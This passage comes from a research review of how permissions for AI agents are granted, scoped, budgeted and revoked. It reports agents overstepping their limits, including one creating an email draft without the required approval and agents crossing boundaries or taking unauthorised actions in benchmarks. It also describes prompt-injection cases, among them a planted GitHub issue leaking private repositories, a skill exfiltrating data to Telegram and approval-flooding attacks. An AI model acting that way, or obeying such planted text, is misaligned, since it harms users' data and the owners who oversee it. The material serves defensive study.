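| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Decided what an automatic reviewer referred to them | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Set four rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules group blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the assistant made a request. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Some forgot or abandoned their earlier views. Participants approved 24 of 56 such requests for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take.

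Nobody knows why this group approved more. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules. The four categories were also so broad that participants had little choice. Most spending rules, for example, had to cover both a necessary airport ride and an unwanted lounge pass. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so an owner's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a policy works.

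Experienced users who set firm rules often make them very broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking for approval. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent much the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

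### What organisations grant

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisation now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter included defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. The other respondents' organisations may still define permissions without counting that among their two main controls.

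The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor. The one expert it quotes works for Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems.

The password company 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that agents could reach unapproved data at about four in ten of these firms, and that 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after a task ended. 1Password is developing a product that issues credentials to agents, so it benefits if companies worry about this. Both surveys also rely on what staff say about their own systems, and staff may not know. In the October survey, 84% claimed to know how AI accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

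### Why broad grants persist

When a user refuses a permission, they immediately see the agent stop working, whereas granting too much usually does no harm until someone misuses it. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in authority just to make progress. Illumio's vice-president of industry strategy told Help Net Security that organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, but rarely do.

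The earlier example of expected costs shows how experience can mislead an owner. There, misdirection cost 50,000 dollars under the broad grant and 500 under the narrow one, which added 0.40 dollars per task in interruptions. Suppose someone misdirects the agent once in every 50,000 tasks, or once in 500 days at 100 tasks a day. Over 500 days, the costs are

broad grant: 50,000 dollars,

narrow grant: 50,000 × 0.40 + 500 = 20,500 dollars.

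The narrow grant costs less than half as much, but on 499 of those days the owner sees only that it wastes 40 dollars and prevents nothing. An employee with a monthly deadline has even less reason to choose it, because the employee deals with the interruptions while the company or its customers bear the loss.

Removing a permission can also be difficult. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it when the user reopened it. The paper also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

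### Asking less often

Each permission request uses some of the attention a person may need for a later, more dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond a certain number, further requests make a system less safe. A system can avoid this by handling routine actions automatically and asking only about serious ones.

This works only if the system recognises the serious ones. Suppose that with fewer requests, people refuse 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, instead of the 5% they refused later. Let m be the share of dangerous commands that the system wrongly lets through without asking. Asking less often is then safer if

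0.17(1 − m) > 0.05, or m < 0.71.

By this estimate, even a poor filter would be better than constant requests. But with a perfect filter, people would still approve 83% of the dangerous commands, so reducing the number of requests is not enough.

Attackers can also create requests on purpose. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker flooding an approver with requests, and the attack always succeeded. When the number of requests was limited, it still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time in most designs.

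Anthropic's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first, reading and searching files, needs no approval. Neither does the second, edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that labels actions as safe or dangerous. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. Because reading files needs no approval, preventing a leak depends on blocking the later step that sends the data out.

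The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier may be worse than carefully reviewing every action, and recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

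### Facts the agent cannot invent

To judge whether to approve an action, people need to know what it will do, and most requests don't include that information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

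An agent's own explanation is a poor guide to whether an action should be allowed, because a mistaken or hijacked agent can give a persuasive reason for a harmful one. Anthropic therefore hides Claude's explanations from the classifier that checks its actions. It also hides tool results, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions themselves. The classifier was worse at detecting actions that went too far when it also received the explanations and tool results.

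A request for a person's approval could also include facts that the surrounding software can check. In the GitHub case, the software could have told the person that the agent was about to publish text in a public repository after reading private ones. Auto mode already gives its classifier information about whether a repository is public. I expect such facts to help people too, but the evidence is indirect. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, though these developers may already have been more careful.

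### Expiry by default

If a permission expires unless someone renews it, the agent's access shrinks when people do nothing. This addresses people's failure to tighten permissions, and it would also have ended the folder access that old Cowork sessions kept.

Expiry also has drawbacks. Every renewal is another request, and a busy user may approve it as automatically as the first. A network administrator told 1Password about a major outage caused by an agent whose credential had expired without anyone noticing. Parkinson and colleagues suggest combining an agent's further needs into a single request to the owner when its allowance runs out, but they haven't tested this.

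### Permission from ordinary actions

Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a system could infer permissions from what users do anyway. For example, picking a photo to attach to a message can give the app access to that photo and no other. The user gets no separate permission request that they might ignore. In Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, choosing a file likewise authorises its use.

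A user could grant an agent access to one contract by attaching it, or to one repository by selecting it from a list. The user would have to make the selection in software that the agent can't operate, because otherwise the agent could make the choice itself.

This approach covers only what the user points to. Someone who asks an agent to repair a broken build hasn't chosen which files it should change, and may be using an agent to avoid having to work that out. The system then has to infer permission from the wording of the request, which is much less reliable. Michael and Roesner set Claude to require approval before using an email tool, but it created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request.

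Anthropic's classifier has the same difficulty. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier counted this as consent to overwrite the project's recorded history.

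## Can software work out the right permissions from the task?

Companies usually give employees permissions by role, because nobody has time to change a person's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make this compromise unnecessary. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the work. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, and people would be spared many decisions they tend to make badly. To find the right permissions, the software can use records of past use, the structure of the tools or the user's request.

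### Learning from past use

Permission mining finds patterns in records and writes rules that reproduce them, as Sanders and Yue's software did with cloud logs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mentions two forms. Role mining infers roles, such as "accountant", from the permissions people already hold. Attribute mining explains the pattern with rules based on properties such as department, for example that people may read their own department's files.

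Suppose the GitHub assistant's log covers 200 tasks, mostly summaries of issues in a repository named "website". The software might produce this rule:

allow list_issues and read_issue if repository = "website".

The rule works for the next summary but blocks the first request to repair a broken build. The software could generalise the rule to allow reading anything in any of the user's repositories. That would cover more future tasks, but it would also allow the reads that the GitHub attack relied on.

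A log can give a rough idea of how often new needs will arise. If k of the n logged tasks needed a set of permissions that no other task in the log needed, the chance that the next task needs a new set is about k/n. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it gives 15% for a log of 200 tasks with 30 one-off sets. It assumes that the user's work stays much the same, so it is too low for someone starting a new project.

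Sharma and colleagues tested how a history affects Permission Assistant, a system in which a model predicts whether the user would permit each call. They used the ordinary tasks and planted attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark TACIT's developers also used. Without a history, Permission Assistant would have allowed the calls needed for 25 of 609 attacks. With a history drawn from other tasks, it would have allowed them for only 4, but the number of ordinary tasks for which it allowed every necessary call also fell, from 82 to 64 out of 92. The history came from the benchmark's answer key, so it was cleaner than a real user's record would be.

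### Choosing the cheapest permissions for a plan

MiniScope needs no log, because it works from the permissions that a service offers through OAuth, a common standard for letting one program use an account on another service. These permissions, called scopes, form a hierarchy in which broad scopes contain narrower ones. According to Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. It selects them by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number choices, and asks the user to approve the result (*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, 2026).

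Such a problem might look like this for the GitHub assistant. Let xₛ be 1 if the software grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cₛ be the scope's cost. The software then has to

minimise Σ cₛxₛ, so that at least one granted scope covers each operation in the plan.

Suppose reading issues costs 1, writing issues (which includes reading them) costs 3 and the broad "repo" scope costs 9. All three cover a summary, so the software picks the cheapest:

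grant read access to issues in "website" for this session.

The answer depends on the costs assigned to the scopes and may not be unique. If a service accepts either of two scopes for posting a comment, and neither contains the other, their costs may be equal. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that MiniScope's developers don't discuss this case. A more serious problem is that the answer also depends on the agent's plan. If planted text has already led the agent to plan to read private repositories, the lowest-cost scopes for that plan include access to them, and the only remaining safeguard is the user's approval.

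### Removing an action to see whether the task needs it

A skill can bundle code with its written instructions, and people publish and install skills much as they do phone apps. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records focused working time. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also tells the agent to collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside Telegram account.

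Often an action is right for one request and wrong for another. A repository skill may collect details of the user's computer and upload a report because the user asked for both. If the user only wants a local summary of risky changes, the same actions are excessive. For a sensitive action a and a request p, SkillScope's developers use the definition

over-privileged(a, p) = not authorised(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p).

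SkillScope maps the skill's instructions and code as a graph of actions and picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates tasks from the graph and runs each one again with the suspect action removed. If the task still succeeds, the action was unnecessary. Finally, it rewrites the skill so that the action runs only under certain conditions. For the repository skill, the new rule might be:

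upload the report only if the request asks for an upload.

In tests, this cut the number of over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every task the researchers checked. But the generated tasks may not resemble what users ask for, and an action that matters only in rare cases can look unnecessary in every generated task.

Wu, Wang and colleagues also ran SkillScope on 68,312 published skills and reported that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, were over-privileged. This figure may be much too high. On a test set of 100 over-privileged and 100 harmless skills, SkillScope's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. That corresponds to 95 correct findings and 6 false alarms. If SkillScope also flagged 6% of the harmless published skills, about 3,900 of its 6,590 findings would be wrong. The 6% is based on only six cases, so the true rate may well be lower,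 but even a 2% rate would produce about 1,250 false alarms.

### Writing a policy from the request

Neither a log nor a list of scopes contains what the user wants today. Conseca, Progent and PAuth therefore start from the request.

Conseca produces a new policy for each task, using only context that someone has designated as trusted. Software then checks the agent's calls against the policy. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in "website", the policy might contain one rule:

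allow list_issues and read_issue if repository = "website"; refuse everything else until the task ends.

The policy is only as good as the choice of trusted context. For example, an outsider who shares a folder with the user can choose the names of the files in it, so file names may be less safe to include than they seem. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) also criticize most systems of this type, which they say include Conseca and Progent, for concentrating on simple prompt injection and often considering only single exchanges between an agent and a tool.

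Progent's rules cover both tools and their arguments, the details that go with a call, such as the name of a repository. A model writes the first version from the request and updates it as results arrive. Progent can narrow the policy without asking anyone, but *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) notes that it needs approval to widen it. After the assistant has listed the open issues, the rule could change from

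allow read_issue if repository = "website"

to

allow read_issue if repository = "website" and number is 12, 14 or 19.

Sharma and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies. The agent completed 87.6% of its tasks both with and without Progent. Progent would have allowed the calls needed for 34 of the 609 attacks. Updating the rules can also make its decisions inconsistent. In 16 cases, it allowed a legitimate call at one point in a task but refused it at another, although the agent could acceptably have done the work in either order.

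PAuth derives permissions from parts of the request, which *Beyond OAuth* (2026) calls "natural language slices". The agent submits the user's task to the servers it needs, and PAuth authorises the operations that the task implies. If the user writes "if the build is broken, open an issue in 'website'", the corresponding rule might be:

allow create_issue if repository = "website" and the latest build failed.

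Its developers built a test from 100 AgentDojo tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them. Some of these calls change a payment's recipient or amount, some use a tool the task doesn't involve, and some skip a condition like the one about the build.

When PAuth "blocks" a call, it asks the user for permission. A perfect score on those 634 calls would therefore mean that it correctly asked the user 634 times, and people often approve requests they should refuse. PAuth also has trouble with tasks that refer to something without naming it, such as "reply to whoever reported the oldest issue". Its developers suggest that the agent look up such details before submitting the task. But the agent would then have to read the issues first, and an attacker's text in them might influence which name it submits.

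### Can a model set the limits for a model?

These methods are somewhat circular, because a model reads the task to decide what a model may do. If the model writing the policy and the agent misinterpret the request in the same way, the policy will permit the agent's mistake. Using a different model to write the policy may help, but models trained on similar text can make the same errors.

Keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy removes one danger. Let q be the request, c the trusted context and u the text that the agent will read during the task. If the policy is

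P = f(q, c),

then P is the same whatever u contains. In the GitHub attack, a policy written from the user's request and a trusted list of tools could have named the public repository, and nothing in the planted issue could have added the private ones. The agent might still have obeyed the issue, but the software would have refused its calls. However, this shows only that a stranger can't influence P, and the model may still write a bad policy on its own.

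Progent's updates do depend on u, because the model reads tool results before it changes the rules. Allowing only automatic narrowing limits the risk. Unless the user approves an expansion, each version of the policy lies within the one before:

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

Planted text could make the policy too narrow and stop the task, but it couldn't give the agent anything outside P₀. It could still direct the agent to misuse what P₀ allows.

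The difficulty returns when the user makes a second request. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that the system could erase everything the agent has read and write a new policy. That is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. They regard it as an open problem to change the policy safely while untrusted text is still in the agent's context.

*MetaPermit* (2026) has the model answer only five questions about each call, such as whether the user's goal is clear, whether the action is risky and whether the tool is necessary. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. An auditor can see which answer led to a refusal. But the model still judges whether the tool is necessary. The developers also derived the five questions from AgentDojo's tasks, so results on AgentDojo may overstate how well the method works.

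### Too narrow and too broad at once

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tested whether models can estimate the permissions a task needs. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks. (PAuth's developers use the same name for an unrelated test.) A model receives the task and the contents of the computer, then lists which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and automatic tests check whether the agent can finish the task and whether attacks succeed.

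*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) both report that leading models left out permissions the work required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. For example, a policy for repairing a build might let the agent read a file of passwords but not run the tests. Telling the model to be more cautious might remove access to the password file, but it wouldn't add the missing permission to run the tests.

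Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 in four defences. All four then allowed fewer of the necessary calls, and three also allowed more of the unnecessary ones. Some of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Even software that understood requests perfectly couldn't always work out the right permissions, because a request may not contain enough information. "Deal with the open issues in 'website'" could mean summarising them, labelling them or fixing the code. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Permissions for summarising and labelling would be enough 90% of the time, though they would usually be broader than necessary. Adding permission to change code would cover every case, but it would let the agent rewrite the website when the user most likely wanted a summary. The software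 could instead ask the user what they meant, though this would take some of their attention.

Agents often guess when a request is vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested vague requests on five combinations of a coding agent (OpenCode, Claude Code or Codex) and a model. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that the action could do widespread damage.

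Sometimes the missing information is in text that the policy writer must not trust. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the payment should change from 1,100 to 1,200. A policy written from the request alone can't include the new amount.

Sharma and colleagues tested several defences on the correct rent payment and three wrong ones, including payments of 0 and 0.01. With Sonnet 5, Progent allowed all four and CaMeL refused all four. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct one. But its model is given the request and the proposed call, not the notice stating the new rent, so it can't have checked the payment against that figure. It probably rejected amounts that were implausible, and might well have allowed a plausible wrong amount such as 1,250.

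### What a defence leaves open

The rent test comes from Ajar, which measures the unnecessary power that a defence would allow. Sharma and colleagues start with a correct solution to each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. At each step, they check whether the defence allows the calls that the task needs and others that it doesn't, such as a call to an irrelevant tool, a call to the right tool with the wrong account, or a call that one of the benchmark's attacks would make. They don't run the agent, so the test can detect a loose policy even if a cautious agent would never use the extra permissions.

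Each unnecessary call c has a weight w(c) that reflects the harm it could do. A reversible action that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one involving money or other people has a weight of 27. The measure, called leakage, is

leakage = total weight of the unnecessary calls allowed / total weight of the unnecessary calls offered.

If a defence faces two needless reads and one needless payment, allowing only the reads gives a leakage of 2/29, or 7%, while allowing only the payment gives 93%. A defence that refuses everything has no leakage, so Sharma and colleagues also report the average share of necessary calls that each defence allows.

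The table gives their results with Sonnet 5 making the decisions. AC4A is an access-control system for which a model writes one policy per task. The last two rows, included for comparison, use policies taken from the benchmark's answers. One policy lists the right tools without restricting their arguments, and the other also restricts the arguments.

| Defence | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
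|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, no history | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | – | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Right tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | – | – |
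| Right tools and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | – | – |

Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more of its tasks with Progent. Permission Assistant allowed the most necessary calls, yet it lowered the agent's task completion by 11 percentage points. Refusing a single necessary call can make the whole task fail. If each of four necessary calls has a 96% chance of approval, all four are approved only 85% of the time.

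The first four defences have overlapping margins of error for leakage, so the differences between them aren't reliable. When the researchers repeat the test, a defence also gives the same answer on only 91% to 98% of calls. Auto mode's leakage is clearly higher, but auto mode is designed to stop destructive or irreversible actions, not to refuse every unnecessary one.

Ajar's results depend on how it defines what a task needs. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from Ajar's rules. If an agent could reach the goal with a tool that the model solution doesn't use, Ajar counts that tool as unnecessary, so Ajar probably overstates leakage somewhat.

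### Why a low attack rate is weak evidence

Benchmarks usually report how often planted attacks succeed, but a low rate can have little to do with the policy. An AgentDojo attack that Sharma and colleagues considered using never succeeded against their agent, even with no defence, so a policy that allowed everything would have had a perfect score.

The benchmark's attacks also cover only a few of the harmful things an agent could do. Restricting the agent to the right tools, with no limits on their arguments, would have stopped 510 of the 609 attacks (84%), but the agent could still have used those tools on any account, file or recipient they accept. Attackers who knew the policy would target the actions it still allowed.

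Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them, as the ToolPrivBench results show. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which between 10.5% and 26.6% of runs included an unauthorised action. Prompt injection led to such actions less often than ordinary pressure did. Ji and colleagues report that their system, SEAgent, stopped every attack in their tests, but they assume, contrary to these results, that agents exceed their authority only when hostile text prompts them to.

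### What else to measure

Surapani and colleagues argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. According to their review, few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. A benchmark that counts only successful attacks provides little evidence of whether a deployment achieves any of them.

Zhou and Zhang recommend examining both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Ajar does this for single calls. *DelegationBench* covers a different skill, knowing when to ask. It notes that many tests confuse asking for permission with asking for information. For example, an agent may know exactly which issue the user means and still need permission to close it.

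Researchers could also report how many questions a system asks its user. PAuth's test counts each question as a successful block, so asking earns the same credit as refusing the call outright, even though it takes the user's attention. Repeated runs would help too, since a model may write a suitable policy for a request in one run and a broader one in the next.

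## How should grants be limited in combination and over time?

An owner who judges each permission separately can miss a harm that takes several of them. For example, stealing private data through prompt injection takes three things. The agent has to read a stranger's text (untrusted input, U), have access to something private (sensitive data, S) and be able to send information out (an external channel, X). Suppose that a theft would cost L dollars and that nothing else can go wrong. The possible losses are then

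loss(U, S) = loss(U, X) = loss(S, X) = 0,

loss(U, S, X) = L.

Granting any two of these permissions adds no loss, and granting the third adds the whole loss, L, whichever one the owner grants last. Assigning a fixed loss to each permission can't represent this. If the values in every pair add up to zero, all three values also add up to zero instead of L.

Checking every combination of tools is impractical, since 40 tools can form 9,880 sets of three. It is easier to mark each tool with the properties it gives an agent (U, S or X) and limit which of these the agent may have at once.

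### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and pointed out that one tool can supply more than one part of it. An email tool gives an agent both private data and text from strangers, and the GitHub server in the 2025 leak supplied all three parts. Even a tool that only loads images can serve as the outward channel, because the agent can put private data into the web address it requests.

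Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people have found such leaks. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. But a user who connects tools from several vendors creates a combination that no single vendor controls, so Willison advises users to avoid the trifecta altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta also widens the external communication property to include changing anything, so the rule covers an agent that a stranger tricks into deleting files as well as one that leaks them.

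Meta gives three examples of agents that follow the rule:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | U and S | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources |
| Web researcher | U and X | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Internal coding agent | S and X | A filter admits material only from trusted authors |

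The rule's main advantage is that it doesn't rely on the model resisting an attack. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The study is a year old and newer models may do better, but an agent with no outward channel can't send data out even if an attacker fools it.

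### Dangerous pairs

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and has the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that S covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without S may change things only where the result matters little to its user's security, such as in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

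This reply defends the rule only by making its result depend on what the owner counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent answers strangers' questions from a company's public account. It holds no private data, but a planted message could lead it to announce a false price. If the owner counts the account as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Otherwise, the agent may post without supervision under the rule.

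The other pairs carry some risk too. An agent with untrusted input and private data but no outward channel can still mislead its user, as happened with the planted hotel recommendation in TACIT's test. An agent with private data and an outward channel can publish the wrong file by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

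Many useful agents also need all three properties, such as an assistant that reads incoming mail, looks up past messages and replies. Under Meta's rule, this assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, reply only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. The last option keeps the assistant most useful, but people often approve requests they should refuse.

### Agents that influence one another

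Several agents can form the trifecta together. Suppose one agent reads customers' emails and account records and writes summaries to a shared folder, and another turns the summaries into posts on the company's website. The first agent can't publish anything, and the second can't read the emails or account records. But an attacker's email could lead the first agent to put account details in the folder, and the second might then publish them.

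Parisel proposes the principle of least autonomy for such cases, which limits what agents can bring about through one another. The analysis starts from a company's structure, drawn as a tree of divisions, departments and teams. For any two resources, let D be the number of levels between the top of the tree and the smallest unit that contains both. The distance between them is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

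where F is a number from 1 to 2 that increases with the sensitivity of the resources. The table shows the distances in Parisel's invented company when F is 1.75.

| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |
| A division, such as Operations | 1 | 0.219 |
| A department, such as Finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| A team, such as Controls | 3 | 0.014 |

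Parisel's influence graph has an arrow from one agent to another if they share a resource or can exchange messages, and if the possible influence reaches a threshold, θ. For agents that share a resource, Parisel measures influence by the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, Parisel assumes influence can run both ways and compares everything either agent can act on.

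In one example, an agent in Finance asks for access to a release and writes supporting evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant access. The first agent can also write a market-risk report, and the second can also read a deployment policy in Engineering, so the influence is 0.219. Parisel sets θ at exactly that value, and the graph shows that the requesting agent can influence the agent that judges its request. Neither agent's permissions look excessive on their own.

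A least-autonomy policy has three requirements. Each agent's reach, including that of the agents it can influence, must stay within a set distance. Someone must have authorised every arrow in the graph. Agents must not be able to combine their powers in ways the policy forbids, such as by influencing whoever approves their access.

The result depends heavily on the owner's choice of θ. An owner might set θ to the smallest distance that crosses an important boundary, or base it on a written statement of acceptable risk. If the owner in the example had chosen 0.3 instead of 0.219, three of the four arrows would disappear, along with both warnings about agents combining their powers.

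Distance in a company's structure is also an imperfect measure of danger. Two agents whose resources all belong to one team could leak that team's secrets while staying far below the threshold. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, as Parisel acknowledges. The graph seems most useful for finding connections that nobody had noticed, and a low score shouldn't reassure an owner very much. The graph also describes permissions only at a single moment.

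### Charging for access

One way to limit access over time is to deduct each use from a budget. The JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed this for secret documents in 2004, using the risk tokens mentioned earlier. The group wanted risk "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" rather than minimized, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2004). According to The Washington Times (2004), it wanted to assess the chance that each transaction would be compromised. Showing someone a document once on a secure screen would therefore count as less risky than giving them a paper copy.

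Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, criticised JASON for offering no uniform way to calculate risk. They defined risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its value, and replaced the choice between "allow" and "deny" with a scale that has two boundaries. The system allows any access below the soft boundary and refuses any above the hard one. Between them, it can allow the access and charge the user for the risk above the soft boundary. For example, if the boundaries are 10 and 100, the system can allow an access with a risk of 30 and charge the user 20 units.

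Each user has a line of risk credit, like the limit on a credit card. Managers periodically compare the user's results with the credit used and adjust the limit. Cheng and colleagues also suggest a market where users can buy and sell units of risk. They say the organisation's total risk stays below the sum of all the credit lines. This is true only of the risk the system deducts from credit, since accesses below the soft boundary use no credit, however many a user makes. Cheng and colleagues admit that their probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about the future and that theirs is at least explicit.

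Budget-aware role-based access control, developed in 2012 and 2013, priced each role according to what the user already held. Parkinson and colleagues explain that users paid for roles from a budget that expired at the end of each round, and that any combination the rules prohibited had an infinite price. Users had a reason to choose cheaper roles because those who ran out of budget quickly were more likely to be audited. However, the designers worried that these decisions would burden users, and that users might spend whatever budget was left just before a round ended.

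An AI agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that software has to enforce an agent's budget.

### How elastic least privilege works

Their own proposal, elastic least privilege, sets three limits on an agent. The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always holds. The owner sets the envelope, which is the most the agent may hold without a policy change. The ceiling is a set of prohibitions that no budget can override. It can forbid single operations, such as deleting a repository, or combinations, such as U, S and X together.

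A component called the issuer lends the agent permissions beyond its baseline. Each loan, or lease, has a maximum length of 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight. With the weights introduced earlier (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), the agent can hold read access for an hour but write access for only 20 minutes. It can also return a permission early. The cost per minute is

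ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the borrowed permissions. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the share of that combination's properties that the session already has. For the trifecta, s is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the issuer refuses any request that would add the third. The factor h is 1 for an agent that has made no recent requests. Each request raises the price of later ones, and the effect halves every 30 minutes in the example below.

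The issuer deducts these amounts from a budget that refills steadily. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its borrowed permissions. If the agent needs something the remaining budget doesn't cover, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve extra credit for that purpose.

The budget limits how much authority the agent can hold over time. Let e(t) be the total weight of its borrowed permissions at time t. The budget starts at b₀ and refills at a rate r, and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. Then, between times t₀ and t₁,

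∫ e(t) dt ≤ b₀ + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ.

This holds because s and h are never less than 1, so the agent uses at least e(t) units per minute, and it can't use more than it has. With a starting budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 per minute, the limit for an hour is 900 units. The agent could therefore read at most 15 extra repositories for the whole hour, or 5 if s is 3.

### A repair and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the system with the GitHub assistant, whose user now has two public repositories, A and D, and 48 private ones. The baseline lets the assistant read issues on A and D, which anyone can write, so every session already has property U.

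The user asks the assistant to repair a broken build in A. Reading the code costs 1.5 units per minute. The assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, then asks for write access. Writing to a public repository adds the property X, so s rises to 3 and the total price rises to about 14 units per minute. Six minutes later, it finishes and returns both permissions. The table compares this with asking for everything at the start. Its middle row is an added calculation that separates the two ways of saving.

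| Plan | Minutes with write access | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Request write access late, return both permissions when finished | 6 | 93 |
| Request both at the start, return them when finished | 12 | 144 |
| Request both at the start, keep them for 20 minutes | 20 | 240 |

Returning the permissions promptly accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, or nearly two-thirds. An owner could get much of this benefit without prices if the surrounding software withdrew permissions as soon as a task ended.

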